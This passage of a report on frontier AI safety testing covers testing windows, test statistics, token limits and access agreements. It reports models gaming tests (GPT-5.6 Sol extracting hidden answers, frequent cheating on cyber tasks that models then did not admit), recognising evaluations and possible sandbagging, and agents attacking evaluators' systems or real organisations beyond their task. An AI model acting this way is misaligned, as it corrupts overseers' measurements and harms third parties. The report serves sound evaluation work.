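The model's refusals were much harder to plan for. On one set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that evaluators could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. Sometimes its response began with a refusal but then gave a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the task's original aims. A simple count of refusals would have made the model look safer than it was.

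SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards, and said it was uncertain whether they would hold. OpenAI had also switched off its biological content filter for the tests. This helped SecureBio measure capability, but the refusal results did not describe the product customers would use. In eight days, with a large stock of ready-made tests, SecureBio could establish what the model knew about biology, but not much of what it would need to know to assess the risk of misuse.

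### How long evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest public record of testing windows. miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. It is second-hand, but it quotes the developers' system cards and the evaluators' reports. It also matches SecureBio's own dates and Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's GPT-4.5 page.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
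|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
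| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figures are not strictly comparable. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. Evaluators who get access a week before launch may have less than a week to test, because their results are due before the launch. The version they test may also differ from the one released. Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas of risk, and its own assessment used the highest score from any snapshot, which an outside evaluator with only one early snapshot cannot do.

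Testing times show no steady trend across all evaluators. METR's rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while UK AISI's fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for its successor. Many developers and evaluators have not disclosed how long testing took, so the typical time could be longer or shorter than the times in the table.

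There is less evidence on testing times for the second half of 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026 and done in partnership with Anthropic, but gives no testing times. The clearest evidence is still from July, when testers told Axios that they were getting days where they had once had weeks. Testers had no window to evaluate Kimi K3 before its release.

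### Why 20 business days?

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, describes an evaluation window of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, describes the same minimum as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest in the table to the recommended minimum of twenty business days, or four working weeks. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, but shared preliminary results on 1 August. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, only six of them weekdays. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended minimum.

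According to the Code, evaluators need time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, and newer methods take longer. It gives 20 days as an example, without showing how it reached that number. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, so the two documents may not be separate estimates, which makes their agreement weaker support. However, METR and SecureBio, two of the Forum's founding members, know from experience how long this work takes.

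Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed account of what evaluators lose when they have less time. In one to three weeks, evaluators can use public benchmarks and basic prompting to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of capability. They usually lack time to design new methods, build agent software suited to the model or repeat failed tests, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access can partly make up for the lack of time. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words need fewer repeated runs to get a precise result.

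A prepared team could therefore save part of the 20 days. It can do the design work months earlier, and most of the debugging too if it practises on existing models. Past evaluations also help. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on its experience with previous systems and asked whether the new model fitted the established trend. This works well for an ordinary new version but helps much less with a model far above the trend, the kind of system for which AEF-1 recommends the full 20 days.

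Longer windows also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers must supervise the testing and perhaps delay the launch, and that the model may change so much that evaluators end up testing the wrong version. These objections matter much less after a surprise release, because the model has already launched and evaluators can test the version that people actually use. The reason to hurry is then that potential attackers can use it too.

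### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. miclchen reports that Apollo said it had less testing time than those dates imply. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because that would have required further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop.

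The model's ability to recognise tests probably caused the difficulty. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have meant that it knew it was being evaluated. Evaluators have to invent scenarios that the model mistakes for real use, because running familiar ones more often does not solve this problem. They cannot know which new scenarios will work until they have the model.

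UK AISI tested the same model in three working days, and Anthropic's system card includes a section on that work. A few days can be enough when evaluators have suitable tests ready and the model doesn't detect that they are tests. Apollo's exact testing time is not public, but Apollo judged it too short for the experiments it still had to develop. The minimum useful testing time therefore depends on the question and how much evaluators can prepare for it. For some questions about deception, even 20 business days might be too few.

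Declining was reasonable, since readers could easily have mistaken a hurried report for evidence that the model was safe. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argued that the few days outside testers now get are not enough, although he expected that proper testing would probably have supported releasing the model. Both claims seem plausible. A short testing window leaves outsiders relying more on the developer's own tests, though it doesn't make the model itself dangerous.

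### Is release the right moment to test?

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks evaluators pay too much attention to public release. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already", he wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July 2026. If he is right, even a thorough evaluation in the last week before launch comes too late. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing, supports his view.

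Existing practice partly meets this objection. In its text, the European Commission asks developers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they may define by the amount of training or the number of users. Developers can run these tests themselves, and the tests need not meet the standards behind the 20-day figure. METR now proposes to study developers' internal incidents and whether the AI agents they use internally could do serious harm without anyone noticing. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan agreed that earlier testing would help but told Axios that it would not solve the underlying problem of containing a system much more capable than its overseers.

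All of this needs the developer's cooperation. Without it, outsiders cannot test a model until it is released. In 2025, for example, METR tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and later DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, and could do so only after their release.

Hobbhahn's argument also concerns harm that a model causes by itself. The release date still matters a great deal for misuse, because criminals who want help with a cyber attack or a weapon generally have to wait until they can use the model. It matters particularly when the developer publishes the weights. Testing during training could make surprise releases rarer among cooperative developers. Most of the remaining surprises would then come from companies that had kept evaluators out, and evaluators could still only start work on those models on release day.

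## How far can a result obtained in a few days be trusted?

Results from the first days after a release can be wrong by chance, because evaluators ran the model only a few times, or systematically, because something about the test pushes every score in the same direction. More runs reduce only the chance error. The reports on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro contain enough detail to work out much of the chance error, and studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how large the systematic errors can be.

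### Chance error in small tests

Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If its true success rate on tasks like these is p, the chance of 41 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^41

The probability of seeing no successes falls to 5% when the true success rate is about 7%. Evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 7%, but not that it is zero. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need 299 attempts that all fail.

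The cyber range result is much less precise. K3 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The most reliable models in earlier testing by UK AISI / CAISI completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If two models were equally reliable, a gap as large as one solve against seven would turn up about 2% of the time, and one against six about 6% of the time. Ten attempts are therefore barely enough to separate K3 from those models on complete solves. Average progress, step 17 against 28.5, is better evidence of a difference because it reflects how far each run got as well as whether it finished.

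A low success rate can still be useful to a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But K3's true rate may not be 10%. If it is at the bottom of the confidence interval, that chance drops to about 5%, and if it is at the top, a success is almost certain.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent in a range, where each one starts afresh and nobody is defending. On a real network, defenders may notice the first failure and block the next attempt. The assumption is also poor for ExploitBench, because each task involves a different flaw. An average rate of 7% might mean that K3 can exploit a few of the flaws fairly often and the rest never, in which case repeated attempts on the rest would not help.

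More range attempts need not cost much. A long run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so a hundred attempts at that price would cost about $8,500. If ten of them succeeded, the interval would narrow to roughly 5% to 18%. In the first week, time and rate limits are likely to be bigger obstacles than price.

### What the aggregate score means

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so that a right answer to a hard question counts for more. Here the students are models and the questions are tasks. The chance that model i solves task j is

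p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), depend only on the difference between them, and on the published scale every 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, which makes little practical difference. Each score has a margin of error of ±28 points, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be between about 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

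The benchmark scores themselves suggest smaller gaps. On the cyber benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about five times as high. On SWE-Bench Verified, the scores were 74% and 81%, and GPT-5.5's odds were only 1.5 times as high. These gaps are smaller partly because a benchmark average includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which dilute the difference.

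The formula also assumes that each model has one ability across all domains, which the results contradict. Opus 4.6 scored 999, so it should have about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. But V4 Pro did slightly better on FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning, and on all three mathematics benchmarks, while falling well behind on cyber. For anyone worried about cyber attacks, the cyber results are therefore more useful than the overall score. Even these can be too broad, since V4 Pro lagged much further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

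For K3, the institutes estimated overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which widens the interval. By a rough calculation, if a model has an even chance on each of 41 tasks and each counts only as solved or failed, the 95% margin is about 106 points either way, enough to change the odds by a factor of 1.8. Narrowing it to V4 Pro's 28 points would take nearly 600 such tasks. ExploitBench gives partial credit, which should narrow the margin somewhat. But the margin covers only chance variation on this kind of task, exploiting a known flaw in one JavaScript engine. If K3 is much better or worse at finding flaws or moving through a network, the estimate of its overall ability could be off by more than the margin.

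### Can fewer tasks do the job?

Item response theory can also save time. A task that a model is certain to pass or fail provides almost no information about its ability. The information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing, so it is highest when the model has an even chance. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and selects a next task that the model has about an even chance of passing.

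This works well for question-and-answer tests. An earlier method, tinyBenchmarks, cut the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, reduced the number of questions by up to 90%. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-question test of common sense, they needed 41 questions, with an average error of 0.157 on an ability scale that runs from about −3 to 3. But they first calibrated the questions with results from more than 3,000 models, and no comparable data exists for a new set of cyber tasks.

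The savings matter more for agents, because each task can take hours and a full benchmark can cost over $2,000. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) tried to predict agents' full scores on two benchmarks from a handful of tasks. They left the new agent's whole model family out of the calibration data, so their test resembles evaluating an unfamiliar model.

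| Average error, in percentage points | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, random tasks, plain success rate | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, adaptive tasks, item response model | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, random tasks, plain success rate | 39.6 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive tasks, item response model | 11.2 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

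Guessing the average score of earlier agents, without testing the new one, gave errors of 14 and 16 points. Five random tasks scored in the ordinary way gave larger errors than this, while estimates from 20 well-chosen tasks were within four points. Johnson and Helm also had another model summarise what the agent did during each task. Adding these summaries cut the error from a single random task on SWE-bench Verified from 13 points to 8.

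An error of three or four points is small enough to place a model roughly but too large to rank close rivals. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that no method of choosing 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, could correctly rank two models 3.5 points apart even 80% of the time. Ranking similar models reliably often took 250 questions, and with that many, random selection worked about as well as more sophisticated methods. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents, with adaptive and simpler ways of choosing SWE-bench Verified tasks giving similar results by about 40 tasks. ExploitBench's 41 tasks are probably too few to reliably rank K3 and Opus 4.8, which scored six points apart.

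These methods are also least suited to a surprise release. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks that had been solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the rankings well, but score predictions became much worse when the new agents differed from the old ones. A large jump in capability can make the selected tasks easy, and Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark when that happens. Leaving out the hardest tasks improves rankings among ordinary models but removes the tasks on which an exceptional model would stand out.

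*Scales++* (2025) avoids some of this dependence on earlier models by choosing questions according to the mental skills they require. With 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it predicted full scores with an average error of 2.9%. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes another approach, a tool that keeps every task but stops repeating those whose results are already clear. In trials on public benchmarks with many planned repeats, it saved 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the estimates. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what evaluators are looking for. A hurried evaluation with few repeats would save less, but the tool could still free computing power for the hard tasks, where evaluators need it most.

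### Weak elicitation and token limits

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. If the model could have solved the task with more, its score is too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
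|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

Tokens still matter in software, where the gains are small because the usual limits are already high. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. Such feedback is often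 realistic for an attacker writing an exploit, who can see whether it works.

Allowing repeated answers also raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points from the first answer to the best level reached. An evaluation that accepts only one answer can therefore substantially underestimate a model's ability, even with a large token budget.

The token limit can have a very large effect on results in cyber tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, the frontier horizon at 80% reliability was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference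 scaling in AI cyber tasks* were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

K3 had 100 million tokens per attempt in the range, but McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they studied in The Last Ones were still improving at that limit. The caps in the V4 Pro evaluation were much tighter. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond, though it weights tokens, so the comparison with other tests is loose. V4 Pro's score of 32% is best read as a lower limit.

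A larger token budget may not change how a model compares with others. When UK AISI repeated its comparison of open and closed models with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. Its estimates of how far they lagged on short tasks did not depend on the lower cap. But newer models generally gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a tight limit could lower a surprisingly capable model's score more than its rivals' scores.

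A team working quickly can check for this at little cost. UK AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. One long run also shows what the model had achieved at every smaller number of tokens, so evaluators can plot success against tokens used and see whether the curve is still rising when they stop. If it is, they should report the score as a lower limit.

A flat curve only rules out gains from running the same setup for longer. Better agent software or further training might still raise the score, but both take much longer to try. UK AISI did not measure how much skipping this work lowered the scores of open-weight models.

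### Faulty hosting and test software

An incorrectly installed model usually looks weaker than it is. It may lose part of its reasoning between steps, stop too early or send commands in a format that the test software cannot read. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from its automated tests and found problems that included tool faults and refusals. A refusal or a broken tool produces the same zero as a lack of ability, so evaluators cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

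Evaluators can check their setup by reproducing a score that the developer has published, as CAISI did for V4 Pro with the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. This check is sensible and quick, but a setup that works for answering questions can still fail during hours of tool use. An agent benchmark would be a better check for an agent test, though differences in prompts and token limits make those scores harder to reproduce. This is probably why CAISI's SWE-Bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Mistakes also happen with familiar models. Technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2, so its score is missing from the published table.

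Evaluators who use the developer's service cannot inspect the installation. A slow or overloaded service may cut runs short, and an unannounced filter may alter the answers. These faults would usually lower scores too.

### Training on public test items

A public benchmark score can instead overstate what a model can do on new problems, because the model may have memorized questions and answers that were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. Tuning a model to well-known tests has a similar effect.

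V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 on familiar public tests and far behind on less familiar ones. Contamination could explain this, but public tests may also have become too easy to separate moderately strong models from the best. A comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, gives some support to the second explanation. V4 Pro led it by one point on SWE-Bench Verified and three on GPQA-Diamond, which are public, and by three on PortBench, which is private. The two models tied on the cyber test. If contamination had inflated V4 Pro's public scores much more than GPT-5.4 mini's, its lead should have shrunk on the private test. Contamination may still have helped both models equally.

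ExploitBench is also public, and write-ups of exploits for some of its flaws may be online. Contamination would inflate K3's 32%, so it cannot explain why K3 failed to achieve full code execution. In general, a poor result on a public test is more trustworthy than a good one if the model was installed properly and had enough tokens. Held-out tests avoid contamination.

### Cheating on tests

A model can also pass a test by exploiting a fault in it. During the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR caught the model hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. How METR counted such attempts greatly changed the model's time horizon at 50% reliability, as the table shows.

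| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as success clearly overstates ability, while counting it as failure may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That evidence would be weak after a surprise release by an unfamiliar developer, because developers' own scores tend to be optimistic and evaluators want to find out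 whether the model has broken the trend.

Every model in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These rates are minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Many of the attempts did not produce a pass. Stronger models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

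Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. UK AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. It warns that pressure to work quickly may make this checking difficult. Small tests are especially vulnerable, because one undetected cheat in 10 range attempts would be enough to produce a result like K3's single solve.

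### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may sandbag, which makes it look less capable than it is, or behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer than it is. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name, despite measures meant to prevent this, and had inferred who one of the human operators was.

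This shows that evaluators can't assume a model is unaware of being tested, particularly when they have had only a few days to disguise the test. It doesn't prove that either model changed its behaviour.

METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably detect more serious problems too. METR said it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It makes sense to find misbehaviour reassuring and its absence worrying if evaluators know how the developer trained and monitored the model. OpenAI had shared information about internal incidents and said that it did not train against the model's written reasoning. After a surprise release, evaluators may know none of this, and then they could not tell from a few days of good behaviour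 whether the model was well behaved or was hiding its misbehaviour.

### Does a success count for more than a failure?

Most of these errors make quick tests miss abilities, which suggests a simple rule that a success shows the model has a capability, while a failure after a few days shows little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. If it can, their quick test will detect this 60% of the time. If it can't, the test will still produce an apparent success 10% of the time because of cheating or a grading error.

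A reported success raises the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to 86%, but a failure lowers it only to 31%. With a more thorough test that detects the ability 95% of the time, a failure would lower it to about 5%. A longer evaluation is therefore valuable mostly because it makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Cheating is the main exception to the rule about successes. When GPT-5.6 Sol passed a software task by extracting a hidden answer, it showed that it could find and exploit a weakness in the test, not that it could do the task. Evaluators should therefore rely on a success only after reading how the model achieved it. They have to do this check within the few days, but reading the transcript of one successful attack still takes far less work than showing that no attack is possible. Even a genuine success is evidence only about similar conditions.

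Failures can be stronger evidence when other models succeed at the same tasks. The leading models achieved full code execution on about half of the ExploitBench tasks, so the tasks were solvable. If K3 had been as good as they were, it would almost certainly not have failed 41 times in a row. The result is strong evidence that K3, as the institutes ran it, was much worse at these tasks than the leading models. Hosting faults and weak elicitation could still explain some of the difference, and the result doesn't show what K3 would do after an attacker had trained it further.

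A failed run can also reveal an ability that the test was not designed to measure. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did not get in, and the task still counted as unsolved. UK AISI reported that in a later incident, during routine cyber testing, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches targets through software they rely on.

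## How can evaluators get access to the model at once?

Evaluators depend on the developer's service to test a closed model, and the most informative tests also require the developer's help. They don't need permission to test an open-weight model, but they have to run it themselves. Kimi K3 was closed for its first eleven days and open-weight after that, so a team may face both problems within two weeks.

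### What each level of access allows

Anyone can test a closed model as a paying customer. This level of access depends least on the developer's goodwill, and it is the right one for testing safeguards because evaluators see the same product an attacker would. It is much worse for measuring capability. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that rate limits (caps on how much a customer can send per minute) may leave too few runs for a reliable result.

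| Access | What evaluators can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public use | How the product behaves and how well its safeguards hold | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Higher usage limits | More precise success rates, and results from longer runs | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | What further training would add |
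| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, deliberate underperformance or a real limit | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Internal documents | The developer's own results, settings and known weaknesses | Whether the developer left something out |

Low usage limits can delay an evaluation. K3's ten attempts at The Last Ones, at up to 100 million tokens each, could have used a billion tokens. To finish that work in five days, evaluators would have to process about 140,000 tokens a minute, day and night. A hundred attempts would give a much more useful estimate of the success rate but would need ten times as many tokens.

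A "version without safeguards" can mean a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or one running without the separate filters that many developers use to screen inputs and outputs. A developer can probably switch off the filters for one account within hours, but it can supply a model without the refusal training only if it has kept one. Evaluators who get a model with only the filters off may still run into refusals, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5.

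With deeper access, evaluators might see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, train it further on their own data, or inspect its internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that simple querying may be enough for a minor update, that a significant jump in capability calls for something like further training, and that a step change may justify full access to the model's internals. In a surprise release, the model that most warrants deep access tends to arrive with almost none. But evaluators need more time to use each extra kind of access, so in the first week they would gain most from higher limits, a version without safeguards, and visible reasoning.

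The same applies to documents, since nobody can absorb a full set of internal evaluation reports in three days. A few pages would be enough for the useful information: the standing instructions the developer gives the model, its tools and recommended settings, a list of safeguards and known vulnerabilities, and a yes-or-no statement on whether the company's own results contradict the outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI has given METR such a yes-or-no statement, according to Charnock and colleagues.

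### Developers' worries and evaluators' complaints

Developers worry about theft, leaks and delay. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and access to its internals might let someone reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator's notes on how to get past the safeguards would be useful to attackers, as would the login to a version that never refuses. Evaluators who work with several companies may also accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

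The evaluators' complaint to Axios was more basic: they often had to share a single rate-limited connection.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. A separate connection with a high limit reveals nothing about how the model works, so fear of theft is no reason to refuse one. It does use some of the developer's computing capacity, which may be scarce in launch week, as Moonshot found with K3. But a billion tokens is a modest amount for a company with many users, and the developer can reserve the capacity in advance.

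Theft and leaks are a greater concern at the deeper levels of access. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries would deal with most of the risk. Developers can use accounts that expire, limit each tester's access to what the job requires, log every action and let evaluators study the model's internals only on company premises or through an interface that never releases the weights. Their view seems right, although it is based on judgement rather than a measured rate of leaks. Setting up these safeguards also takes staff time, which is another reason to do it before an emergency.

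Delay is much less of a worry after a surprise release, because customers already have the model.

### What an agreement should settle beforehand

Without an agreement already in place, negotiation could easily use up the first week. Charnock and colleagues want the parties to settle access rights, security, independence and legal protection before an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's. An agreement for surprise releases would also need a trigger, a deadline and a guaranteed level of use.

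The trigger for access should be an event that nobody can dispute, such as a developer opening a new model to customers or publishing its weights. Major upgrades to an existing model should count as well. A capability threshold is a poor trigger because someone has to test the model to know whether it has crossed it. Charnock and colleagues also consider assessments that begin when the evaluator chooses, which would help if a model's ability became clear only weeks after release.

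Deadlines should be in hours or days. Reasonable ones might be 24 hours after the trigger for a working connection and three days for a version of the model without safeguards. The two sides could set up the account months earlier and test it regularly on older models. Otherwise they may discover on release day that a password has expired or that the only person who can approve access is on holiday.

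The phrase "adequate access" is too vague for usage limits. The agreement should set a rate limit in tokens per minute for each evaluator, state that other testers will not share that limit, and name someone who can raise it.

Developers and evaluators both need confidentiality. The developer wants to protect its technology and unreleased products. Evaluators want to know that the developer will not keep their private test questions, train on them or adjust its filters to recognise them.

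The developer should at least promise not to sue evaluators or close their accounts for good-faith testing, even when their requests look malicious. It cannot waive anyone else's rights, which matters because agents in UK AISI's tests have acted against real people and organisations. US law on computer intrusion generally requires intent, so it treats accidents differently from deliberate attacks. However, the executive order of June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and it made no exception for evaluators. Evaluators therefore need legal advice and strong containment as well as the developer's promise.

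The developer's review of a report before publication also needs a time limit. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove narrowly defined sensitive information during this review, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the removals affect the conclusions. For a rapid assessment, the developer might get two days, after which the evaluator may publish.

Disputes will still arise over things nobody foresaw. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer should give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. With only a few days, the evaluators may have no time to argue, but they can at least report what they asked for and why the developer refused.

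Another approach is to place evaluators inside the company before a release. They would already know its systems and staff, and would not have to negotiate access from scratch. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised outsiders employee-like access. Those evaluators would mostly study how companies use AI internally, so they would need additional expertise to judge other risks, such as biological ones. This approach also doesn't work if a developer refuses to admit evaluators.

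### CAISI's agreements and the June executive order

No existing arrangement gives evaluators a right to test any new model within days. Some provide fast access if the developer cooperates, and others can compel a developer to provide access, but probably not quickly.

| Arrangement | Could it work within days? | Does it bind a developer that refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Yes, with five US developers | No announced penalty |
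| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Yes, if the developer comes forward | Not formally |
| UK AISI's voluntary access | Yes, if the developer agrees and the US government does not object | No |
| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | Possibly, but unlikely | Yes, with fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, but it requires audits, not rapid testing |
| White House accord | No | No |

The CAISI agreements are the most practical of these. By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its staff therefore have contacts at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and some experience of setting up access to models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.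 NIST described the agreements as flexible enough for a rapid response but announced no deadline for access.

They would help most if one of those five companies produced a model far stronger than expected, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in April 2026. They would not help with Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, the developers whose models CAISI has had to assess without advance access.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners,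 and can work with the government to choose those partners.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also describes the cut from 90 days to a month. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days for the model, since the period ends when trusted partners get it.

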